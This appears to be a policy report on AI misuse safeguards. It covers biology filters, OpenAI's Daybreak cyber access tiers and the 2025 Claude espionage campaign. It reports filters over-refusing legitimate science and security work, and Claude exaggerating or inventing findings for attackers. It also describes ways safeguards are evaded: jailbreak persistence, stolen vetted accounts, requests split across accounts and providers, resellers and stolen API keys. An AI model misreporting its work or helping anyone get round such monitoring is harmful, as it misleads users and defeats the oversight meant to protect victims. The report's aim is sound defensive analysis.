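The average refusal rate over all traffic also does not show how much the filter affects biologists. If 2 per cent of exchanges concerned biology and all the refusals were among them, an overall rate of 0.05 per cent would mean the filter refused one biology request in forty. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

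Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was a much more extreme case because its filter blocked nearly all biology. When the filter blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead. The arrangement drew an immediate backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic replied in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while the company refined the filter.

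The same post explains why the line is hard to draw. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. People who want to do harm can describe their work in the same terms.

In August Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from experts, retrained the classifier and reported that about 85 per cent fewer biology requests were going to the weaker model. Doctors and students benefited most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and the company acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It also kept a safety margin, so the filter still blocks requests that are very probably harmless.

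The 85 per cent figure covers false alarms but not the harmful requests that the classifier misses. A company can reduce false alarms by training a better classifier or simply by letting more requests through. Anthropic said it had verified that the new version would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish how many such requests the old and new versions missed.

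Outsiders can at least measure how often a filter blocks harmless questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a test in which a pseudonymous tester put harmless academic multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 at its launch, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a control, and counted how many the filter blocked. The tester warns that Anthropic can adjust the filter at any time without changing the model, so the results soon go out of date. A regulator would have to repeat the test regularly, which would be cheap.

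Researchers can ask for an exemption. Sonnet 4.5's filters target extended work towards a weapon, not general science. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* explains how customers can report a wrong block and offers separate access for dual-use research. The company has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life scientists access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, they can also apply for that model, which the company offers to vetted organisations. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

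These exemptions came late. When Anthropic published *Claude accelerates protein design* in August, with results obtained using Mythos and Opus models, life-science research tasks were still blocked in its most capable model. The company called an access programme for scientists one of its highest priorities. The delay gave its own staff an advantage over the university laboratories that might have checked or extended their work.

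Vetting by organisation suits a pharmaceutical company with a compliance department better than a retired professor or a small laboratory in a country the provider knows little about. Providers have reason to be cautious, because anyone who steals an exempt account gets past the filter without a jailbreak. But a scientist who is refused an exemption should at least get a reason and a way to appeal. A provider could also grant narrower exemptions, for instance for toxicology but not virology, so that a stolen account would give the thief less access.

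### From two companies to a common standard

Anthropic and OpenAI use broadly similar systems, but their first checks differ. OpenAI's low-compute first check tests only whether an exchange concerns biology, whereas Anthropic's screens for attempts to get round the safeguards, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Both companies also pay outsiders to look for weaknesses. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI publishes GPT-5.5 system card detailing safety testing* reports that OpenAI opened a biology bounty alongside GPT-5.5.

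Other large providers seem to vary in how much they disclose. xAI's card for Grok 4 has gaps, and scores range widely in Stelling and colleagues' comparison of safety frameworks. But a provider that publishes little may still run a good filter.

Even detailed disclosure can leave outsiders with little to check. *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards*, a review of OpenAI's system card, argues that the company's standard for securing the model is so vague that a claim to have met it is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". A claim to have met a rule that required only "appropriate filters" would be just as hard to disprove. Anthropic did have the UK and US governments' AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI test versions of its filters, which is better evidence than results from its own staff.

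Two companies use these filters, but both are rich, so their experience doesn't show that smaller providers could do the same. Filters are now inexpensive to run, but a smaller provider would still have to pay experts to write the rules and red-teamers to test the filter. A probe also needs access to the model's internal numbers, so a downstream company that rents a hosted model can't add one. Smaller providers could share rules and training examples, or buy a finished classifier, but a jailbreak that worked against one provider's filter would then probably work against the others.

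There is still a strong case for requiring every provider to install filters on hosted models that can help novices make known weapons. A filter on one model protects much less if an attacker can get the same help from a rival's unfiltered model. Each provider that adds a filter therefore makes the existing filters more useful, but a voluntary arrangement gives the last few companies little reason to join. For a model well below CB-1, the same filter would inconvenience biologists for almost no benefit.

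Such a rule should specify results and leave the design to the provider. If a legislature had copied Anthropic's design into law in early 2025, companies would have to run separate checks on requests and answers at nearly 29 times the cost of the newest system, with no sign of better protection. A more useful rule would require outside tests of how many dangerous requests a filter misses, and a published rate of wrong refusals among biology requests. Requiring both would prevent a provider from improving one figure by letting the other get worse unnoticed.

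## Restricted access to cyber capabilities

Filters work fairly well for biological weapons because few people have an innocent reason to ask for the most dangerous help. In cybersecurity, defenders need equivalent help every day. A company that wants to repair its software has to find the flaws first, and it often has to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. Attackers do the same work for a different purpose. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it take much the same reasoning, so a filter that blocked one would regularly block the other. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that the reasoning is exactly the same for system code, which is slightly too strong because a working exploit is often harder to produce.

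The wording of a request also doesn't establish whether the user is authorized. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", but the model can't check whose code it is. OpenAI's rules let users test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, but that permission is usually in a contract that the model can't access.

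### From routine requests to clearly harmful ones

The uses that OpenAI permits at each level of access suggest four rough groups of requests.

| Requests | Examples | OpenAI's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Reviewing one's own code, planning for likely threats, writing patches | Open to everyone |
| Mainly defensive | Analysing captured malware, ranking reported flaws, investigating a break-in | Fewer refusals for vetted users |
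| Offensive but often legitimate | Writing and testing exploits, penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems) | Mostly refused, except for approved organisations |
| Clearly harmful | Stealing passwords, deploying malware, unauthorised or destructive tests | Forbidden to everyone |

Legitimate offensive work causes most of the difficulty. OpenAI published an example in which a user asked GPT-5.5 for an exploit for a publicly documented flaw. By default, the model declined and offered tools for finding affected software and searching logs for signs of attack. With trusted access, it built the exploit. The default answer is enough for someone who only wants to install the patch, but a tester who has to convince a reluctant client to shut down a system may need the exploit.

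### OpenAI's path from High to Critical

OpenAI's safety framework has two levels of cyber capability that matter here. By "High", OpenAI means that a model can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. "Critical" requires more independence. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

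- it can find and exploit zero-days, flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released to the public in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests and ran classifiers to detect suspicious activity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company sent requests from flagged accounts to another model, and users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining a new trusted-access programme. OpenAI accepted that joining wouldn't suit everyone and planned to judge individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases.

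In April OpenAI added more tiers of access and offered users in the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned for security work. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version of its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in June. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out that Astra, a general-purpose model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that it had.

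A Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the model's weights. Many of these controls also guard against the model acting without authorisation. To prevent misuse, OpenAI requires safeguards that "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems or to carry out attacks on them from start to finish, but it doesn't quantify "robustly".

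It did publish one relevant result. In its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous general-purpose model. The failure rate therefore fell from 41 per cent to 8.5 per cent. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made eight attempts would have about an even chance of getting through at least once:

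1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51

Real attempts to get past a model's refusals aren't independent of one another, and OpenAI backs up those refusals with classifiers and account monitoring. But if nobody tracks repeated attempts, persistence clearly improves a user's chance of success. This is a good reason for OpenAI's decision to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

### What the leading companies agree on

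Other companies set their thresholds differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) compares six of them.

| Company | Threshold in brief |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
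| Google DeepMind | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Automates the compromise of a well-protected corporate network; automates the exploitation of critical unknown flaws before defenders can fix them; or enables widespread fraud |
| Microsoft (High) | Gives meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks to people of low to medium skill |
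| OpenAI (High) | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |

Two dangers recur in these policies: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out an entire attack by itself. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major step, and several refer to well-protected targets.

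The providers' thresholds agree only loosely. A model that can help an amateur plan a disruptive attack on a power company, but needs the amateur's guidance at every stage, might reach Microsoft's threshold and stay below Meta's first two, which require automation. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that nobody has settled how much help is "significant" or which protections make a target well defended. It also notes that the policies generally neglect highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who may be capable of the greatest harm. It leaves open whether a threshold should count the combined effect of helping many novices a little.

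The Forum drew these conclusions from discussions among its member companies, so they show what the industry is prepared to accept but are weaker evidence that the thresholds are set correctly.

### How strong the evidence of danger is

Restricting access makes sense only if the models can do real damage. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to develop exploits from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the test had leaked into the training data, so it built another from 20 high-severity flaws that had become public more recently. On this new test, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

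OpenAI ran these tests on its own model and sells access to it. Repairs by other companies are better evidence, because a software maker has no reason to fix a flaw that doesn't exist. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that Google fixed a high-severity flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine that OpenAI had found with an earlier model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. That model had also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, yet OpenAI rated it High but not Critical, so the boundary between the levels evidently leaves a lot to judgement.

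GPT-6 Cyber, announced in November, wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol under similar conditions, according to *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian-language news report from kv.by. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, from The Vanguard USA, cites TechCrunch for the $1.2 million cost of the Linux work, which is about $1,270 for each of the 948. TechCrunch describes the 948 as potential issues for which OpenAI prepared patches, so the accounts differ on what was counted. Even so, an organised criminal group could probably afford a smaller search of the same kind.

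Exploiting one flaw is only part of an attack on an organisation. Researchers test the rest on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to complete many connected steps. The UK and US AI institutes used one in their joint test of OpenAI's o1 in 2024, according to the Forum's list of published evaluations. A range tests planning and persistence better than separate puzzles do, but the Forum warns that ranges may be unrealistic because no defenders are present. In a real company, a careless intruder may set off an alarm, leading staff to disconnect machines and change passwords.

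Two models could both complete a 30-step attack every time on a cyber range without defenders, yet differ widely in how often they would succeed on a real network. If each step of the first model's attack had a 2 per cent chance of alerting someone who then stopped the attack, that model would finish about 55 per cent of the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). If the second model had a 10 per cent chance of this at each step, it would finish about 4 per cent of the time (0.90³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

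A clumsy model that sets off alarms could still be dangerous. An attacker who tried 500 companies with a 4 per cent success rate would break into about 20 of them, and many small organisations have nobody monitoring alarms. A good result on a cyber range is therefore reason enough for a provider to take precautions, though it can't show how often attacks would succeed in practice.

### Who gets more than the public version

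Strict safeguards can block legitimate work. Defenders reported high refusal rates across the leading companies' models in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI warned that Astra's checks could interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. When this happens in software that uses Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports.

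OpenAI's answer is Daybreak, the present form of its trusted-access programme. It introduced two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue is for ordinary defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for advanced research, penetration testing and exploit development. OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced offensive tasks at each level:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
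| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary account | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference because the model still refused requests, as it had learned to in training. OpenAI had switched off the filters around the model for Blue users, but it had to train a separate model to remove most of the learned refusals. The test covers only advanced tasks, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with the defensive work it is meant for, such as analysing malware.

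Anthropic offers the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1 and to vetted users as Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. OpenAI now takes a similar approach with Astra, which refuses fewer requests from Red organisations, but it still trains separate cyber models.

If a provider uses a single model for both its public version and its version for vetted users, tests of the model's underlying abilities apply to both. But a jailbreak of the public version could expose nearly everything that vetted users have. Training a separate model for vetted users should reduce this danger, because the public has no access to its extra abilities.

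In August, though, those extra skills were modest. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote better vulnerability reports than GPT-5.6-Cyber and did better on ExploitBench in its standard setting. Red users were often getting a model that was more willing but no more able. The gap was clearer by November, when GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3 per cent of the flaws in a test of web applications and Astra found 32 per cent.

### How OpenAI checks its users

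Suppose a hospital hires a freelance tester to look for weaknesses in its network, and she wants help from OpenAI's models. She must be at least 18 and have a paid account. She must then set up two secure ways of signing in, including a physical security key, and save recovery codes. After that, she verifies her identity and registers the key for Daybreak. In making its decision, OpenAI considers her identity, the risk, her intended use and her ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly.

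If OpenAI approves an individual applicant who does security work for a hospital, she gets Blue access. She can then use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals to analyse suspicious files or rank the hospital's known flaws. To prove that an attacker could exploit one of those flaws, she needs Red access. Red is closed to individual applicants, with some exceptions, but a consultancy doing the same job for the hospital can apply.

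Organisations go through a separate review, and their administrators choose which staff have access. The extra capabilities are off by default. Customers may not resell Daybreak or build it into their own products, because OpenAI would know nothing about the final users. This ban prevents the problem illustrated by Tern, the invented company from the discussion of AIUC-1, which lets anonymous shoppers reach a model through its chat window.

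To use GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation also needs separate approval and must connect from internet addresses on an approved list. If OpenAI normally keeps none of the organisation's data, the organisation must set up a special form of safety processing as well.

### Changes since October

OpenAI has tightened access for individuals. Since 1 October, individuals who already had Daybreak have needed a physical key to keep it. In August OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals, but by late November it no longer accepted applications from individuals for Red.

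Blue has also fallen behind the newest models. When OpenAI announced Astra's rating in September, it said it would expand access for advanced defensive work through Blue after an initial group of testers. In late November, Blue users still had the same safeguards as everyone else on Astra and on the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said it was working on the change. kv.by reports that in one of OpenAI's tests of exploit development, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks, while Astra with Blue access refused them all.

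OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced the new model on 5 November, initially for a limited group of Red customers. O'Shei reports that security teams at Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks are using it. OpenAI rated it Critical, the same rating as Astra. The company has therefore given its most permissive treatment to one of its most capable cyber models, and relies on vetting customers to make that safe.

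### Small defenders and foreign researchers

Vetting tends to favour large organisations. The Forum warns that smaller ones may lack the staff to meet strict requirements and so lose access to useful AI. O'Shei also points out that large companies depend on open-source software, whose maintainers have no corporate security budget. The companies get early access, while the maintainers have to deal with the flaws that other people's tools find.

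Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and OpenAI's current rules don't allow it to approve accounts there, whatever the applicant's record. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers also complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI replies that it uses objective criteria and identity checks so that legitimate defenders of all sizes can qualify. In February it offered $10 million in credits for defensive work, and by October its *Daybreak* page was advertising $1 billion. Credits can help a small hospital pay for the service but are no use to an applicant who fails the vetting.

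OpenAI searches open-source software for flaws at its own expense and prepares patches, so maintainers can benefit without applying for access. They still have to review each patch, however, and several hundred at once would be a heavy burden for a small project.

### Cheating the identity checks

The Forum lists several ways trusted access can fail. People can fabricate credentials or change employers, legitimate organisations may employ dishonest staff, and manual vetting is hard to expand. A physical key protects a user's account if the password is stolen, but it does not stop a dishonest applicant, who can buy a key.

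OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked the users to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. The company apologised and called the fault its own error. Presumably, some of those users had done nothing wrong and lost a tool they relied on.

OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. If there were 5,000 and one in a thousand was dishonest or had lost control of an account, five attackers would have capabilities that ordinary users lack. Far more attackers would have those capabilities if access were open to everyone, and the provider would hold identity records, registered keys and a history of use for these five accounts. An identity check can't establish good intentions, but it makes attackers easier to trace and makes it harder for them to return after a ban. It works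 best alongside monitoring, because a provider needs to see what approved users do to know whom to ban.

### Who counts as a defender

The objection that companies shouldn't decide who is a defender is the hardest to answer. OpenAI's criteria include whether an applicant can strengthen the "broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a matter of opinion. If an applicant fails verification, customer support can't overturn the decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also sells a security tool, Codex Security, so some applicants may be its competitors. There is no sign that it has refused anyone for being a competitor, but a rejected competitor would have no way to find out whether that was the reason.

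Someone has to decide who gets access, and the provider knows most about what its model can do. The provider also has some reason to keep its fraud checks secret, since a full explanation would help impostors pass them. But it could give rejected applicants a general reason and let someone outside the original team review the decision. National cybersecurity agencies or professional bodies could also vouch for applicants who have no company behind them, such as academics and open-source maintainers.

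### Whether any rule requires identity checks

None of the European, American or private rules discussed so far requires a provider to check the identity of users who want cyber capabilities. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest by listing staged access for vetted users as an option.

Identity checks can become binding indirectly. If a company that has signed the EU's Code relies on vetting to keep a model's risk acceptable, it has to test whether the vetting works. In California, a large developer that promises identity checks in its published framework can be fined for not carrying them out. But California's narrow definition of catastrophic risk excludes most attacks that a person directs, so the developer could omit the promise.

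A direct requirement would be reasonable if it applied only to the most dangerous work. If a provider's model can produce working exploits for unknown flaws, the provider could be required to verify users before lifting its usual refusals for them, and to give reasons when it rejects an applicant. Routine code review should not require verification. A regulator could check compliance by submitting applications with false credentials and counting how many the provider approved. It could also submit applications from genuine small defenders and count how many the provider rejected.

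## The 2025 Claude espionage campaign and the monitoring of accounts

An identity check happens before a user gets access, so it can't catch someone who later steals a vetted customer's account. A provider also has to monitor what its users do. In the best-known case, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that spies had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack companies and government agencies.

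### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

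Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In a shorter summary, the company says people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results.

Claude's safeguards did not stop the early stages of the campaign. Anthropic noticed it in mid-September 2025, after sustained activity triggered its detection systems. It immediately opened an investigation and spent ten days working out how far the campaign reached, while banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and passing information to the authorities. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began developing ways to detect such attacks earlier. Anthropic published its findings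 on 13 November.

When a provider bans accounts in the middle of an investigation, the attackers learn that someone has noticed them, and the provider can no longer see what they do next. But if the provider leaves the accounts open to gather evidence, the attackers can keep using its model to break into victims' systems. Anthropic's choice to ban accounts during the investigation seems right for an attack in progress.

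### Doubts about the claims

Several security researchers thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Daniel Card called the disclosure "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, and Kevin Beaumont criticised the company for publishing no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses and domain names, that others can look for in their own systems. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that defenders also got no hint of how Anthropic had identified the group. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* adds that a few successes among dozens of targets hardly demonstrate a dangerous new capability.

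Anthropic also corrected its summary the day after publication. It had written that Claude made thousands of requests per second, but at the peak of the campaign Claude made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

The dispute over autonomy is partly about whether to measure time worked or control over decisions. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. If Claude took two hours and the person took ten minutes, Claude did about 92 per cent of the work by time (120 ÷ 130), but the person still decided whether the attack went ahead. Anthropic's percentage could therefore be accurate even if people kept close control. The distinction matters under California's SB 53, because its clause on cyberattacks applies only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. On the narrower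 reading, the clause would not cover GTG-1002.

The missing evidence is a more serious problem, because nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the attribution or search for further victims. The company has partly addressed this for later cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which lists addresses and domains that several newer groups used. The list doesn't settle how independently Claude worked in 2025. The computer scientist Toby Murray argues in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that AI-enabled attacks will continue whatever the details of this one, and later evidence supports him.

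### From a suspicious request to a ban

Monitoring works by combining weak signals. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and a certain kind of request, such as mapping a company's network, is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. A single request of this kind raises the odds to only about 1 in 50,000. But if every further request counts as independent evidence, the odds double each time, and after 20 requests they are

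2²⁰ ÷ 100,000 ≈ 10.5,

or about ten to one that the user is an attacker.

Real requests aren't independent. A professional tester who maps one network will probably map another, so 20 such requests are much weaker evidence than the formula implies. The provider also has to consider how fast the account sends requests, who pays for it and whether the targets relate to the customer's business. Speed alone proves little, since a legitimate coding agent also makes several requests a second.

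Linking accounts matters for the same reason. If an attacker spreads the 20 requests over four accounts, each shows only five, and the odds for each stay at about 1 in 3,000. Providers connect accounts through shared addresses, payment details or infrastructure. Anthropic traced one biology account to proxies (intermediary computers that hide a user's location) because accounts it had already banned used them too. But links can mislead. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a Russian team that was developing software for armed drones, and eight of those accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work. A shared office connection could link innocent colleagues to an attacker.

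A human reviewer should therefore look at the evidence before a ban, at least for business accounts, where a mistake could halt a whole company's work. The reviewer can also identify the victims, which an automated flag usually can't.

A ban alone often achieves little. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude, who was back within days. Telling victims, the authorities and rival providers can do more lasting good, because victims can change stolen passwords, the authorities can pursue people whom a company can only lock out, and rival providers can search for the same group on their own services.

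### What a provider can't see

Some attackers use several companies' models in a single operation. TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT to breach government agencies* describes one attacker who targeted nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, in a case investigated by the security company Gambit. Claude Code generated and ran about 75 per cent of the remote commands, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 turned stolen data into 2,597 reports. The traffic to OpenAI may have looked like a business summarising its own server records.

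Under a zero-data-retention agreement, a provider doesn't store a business customer's requests or the model's answers, so there is no history to examine. A filter can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but nobody can later compare that request with earlier traffic. The platform for life scientists used a zero-data-retention service to hide its content, and its users could still reach Claude through that service after the bans.

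When many people use Claude through a reseller, the provider may see only one account.Anthropic found that a single account was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of the attackers in a CrowdStrike investigation reached Claude through a Chinese proxy service, according to kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*.

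Stolen access is harder still to detect because most of the account's history comes from an honest customer. A French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model, and mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners. A provider that bans such an account cuts off the victim of the theft. Two-step verification doesn't solve the problem. @IT's *「パスワードを変えた」「2段階認証も有効にしている」* reports that thieves took over Claude sessions that users had already logged in to, and that Anthropic emailed the people affected.

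### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including people working alone. CrowdStrike found something similar in a campaign by a Chinese espionage group it calls Vapor Panda, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). People picked the targets and set the goals, and AI agents chose the commands. In one intrusion, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens.

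| Campaign | Reported by | Organisations targeted | Confirmed intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Chinese espionage (2025) | Anthropic | About 30 | "A handful" |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Anthropic | More than 20 | At least 8 |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage group | Anthropic | About 50 | At least 2 |
| GTG-50029, French-speaking hacktivist | Anthropic | 42 | At least 14 |
| Vapor Panda, over 11 days in October | CrowdStrike | More than 200 | 9 |

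The hacktivist got into a third of his targets and Vapor Panda into fewer than one in 20, but these rates aren't comparable because each investigator decides what counts as a target. Vapor Panda's agents ran mostly on DeepSeek and partly on a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify, so no American provider could have seen the whole campaign.

CrowdStrike and Gambit don't sell the models they write about, so they are more reliable sources than Anthropic on whether such attacks happen. But security companies also profit from alarm, so their claims need checking too. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* reports thefts from more than 400 Latin American institutions, based on research by the startup Straiker. Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) describes the 400 as targets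 and says the scale of the damage still needs independent confirmation.

These reports cover only misuse that was detected. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of the company's bans chosen because it had enough detail about them. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* reports that 67.3 per cent used AI to prepare attacks. This figure describes only the sample, and undetected attackers may behave quite differently. Other providers publish less. OpenAI's October report on influence operations didn't disclose how many accounts the company had banned, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

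A rise in reported cases does not prove that misuse has risen, since detection may have improved. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This may be because those models have stronger safeguards, or because the company missed malicious activity that did occur.

Campaigns discovered by outsiders allow a rough estimate of how much misuse a provider misses. If security companies independently found ten campaigns that used Claude, and Anthropic had already banned the accounts in six, its detection rate would be about 60 per cent. The estimate would be too high if Anthropic and the security companies both mostly find careless attackers. In the CyberCartel case, Straiker shared its research with Anthropic, which then blocked the group's access. Providers could make the calculation possible by stating in every case whether their own systems, a victim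 or an outside researcher raised the alarm.

### What the law could require

Large providers already monitor accounts, so they could feasibly meet a legal duty to do so. It is harder to decide how far that duty should extend. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits companies to the personal data they need for a stated purpose. Its Digital Services Act also forbids governments to impose general monitoring on online intermediaries, though it is unclear how far that protects users of AI models. In the United States, online services must report child sexual abuse material they find but have no duty to search for it. If the government forced companies to search, courts might treat the searches as government searches and require warrants.

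A narrower duty would be easier to defend if it covered products that run commands and operate other software, but not plain conversation. It couldn't apply only to vetted users of special cyber models, because GTG-1002 used an ordinary coding product and mostly standard open-source tools.

A minimum retention period would help investigators, who can't reconstruct a campaign from deleted records, but it would also create a large store of private material. The hypothetical provider from the discussion of filters, with 100 million exchanges a day, would hold 3 billion exchanges after 30 days and 36.5 billion after a year. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made telecommunications companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years, even though those records didn't include what people had said.

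A reasonable compromise would be to store all exchanges for thirty days and flagged ones for a year. At that provider's rate of false alarms, only about one exchange in 2,000 would be stored for the full year. Thirty days would barely cover a campaign as long as the hacktivist's. Customers such as hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want nothing stored, so the rule could still allow them zero retention if they gave up the riskiest capabilities.

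Reporting deadlines already exist in the EU and some American states, mostly for incidents that have caused serious harm. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) also proposes that governments require developers to disclose incidents on an ongoing basis. Because most automated alarms are false, the time allowed for reporting should start only when a reviewer confirms an attack. Providers should tell victims first, because victims can act immediately. A notice to a victim needn't name the suspected user, so it reveals little private information, but a police report normally does and should therefore require stronger evidence.

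Sharing information between firms is the only one of these measures that addresses work split across several models. Anthropic already shares some information voluntarily, and told other AI companies about the platform for life scientists. Exchanging attackers' addresses and methods is unlikely to help rivals coordinate prices or jointly shut out a competitor, which competition law forbids. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted such exchanges from antitrust law, though the Act's original term ended in September 2025.

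A shared list of banned customers would be much riskier. If a provider banned 10,000 accounts a year and was wrong about 2 per cent of them, 200 innocent customers would lose one tool, but a shared list could cut them off from every leading model. Each company should therefore investigate for itself before it bans anyone. Sharing also depends on trust between providers, which is scarce. Anthropic is unlikely to share much with DeepSeek, which it accuses in the same September report of training models on Claude's answers without permission.

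### The civil liberties objection

A provider has to scan the activity of many people who have done nothing wrong to find a few attackers. Users tell AI models about their illnesses, debts, marriages and political views, often in more detail than they would type into a search engine. If they think a company may read, store and pass on what they write, some will stop asking about these subjects. Journalists and dissidents have the most to lose. No judge approves the scanning, and users usually don't find out that it happened.

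Anthropic provides some of the best evidence for this objection. It examined 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It banned the accounts in its five published biology cases, but said it was not claiming that the scientists meant harm. At least some of those bans were for using Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic also says that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" of defensive value, and suggests that this information could support government policy and, in extreme cases, law enforcement. A government could then use a company's records to get information that it would need a warrant to collect itself.

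Monitoring also reaches people who never agreed to it. Anthropic reports that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. While investigating, Anthropic saw those customers' internal documents, code and login details.

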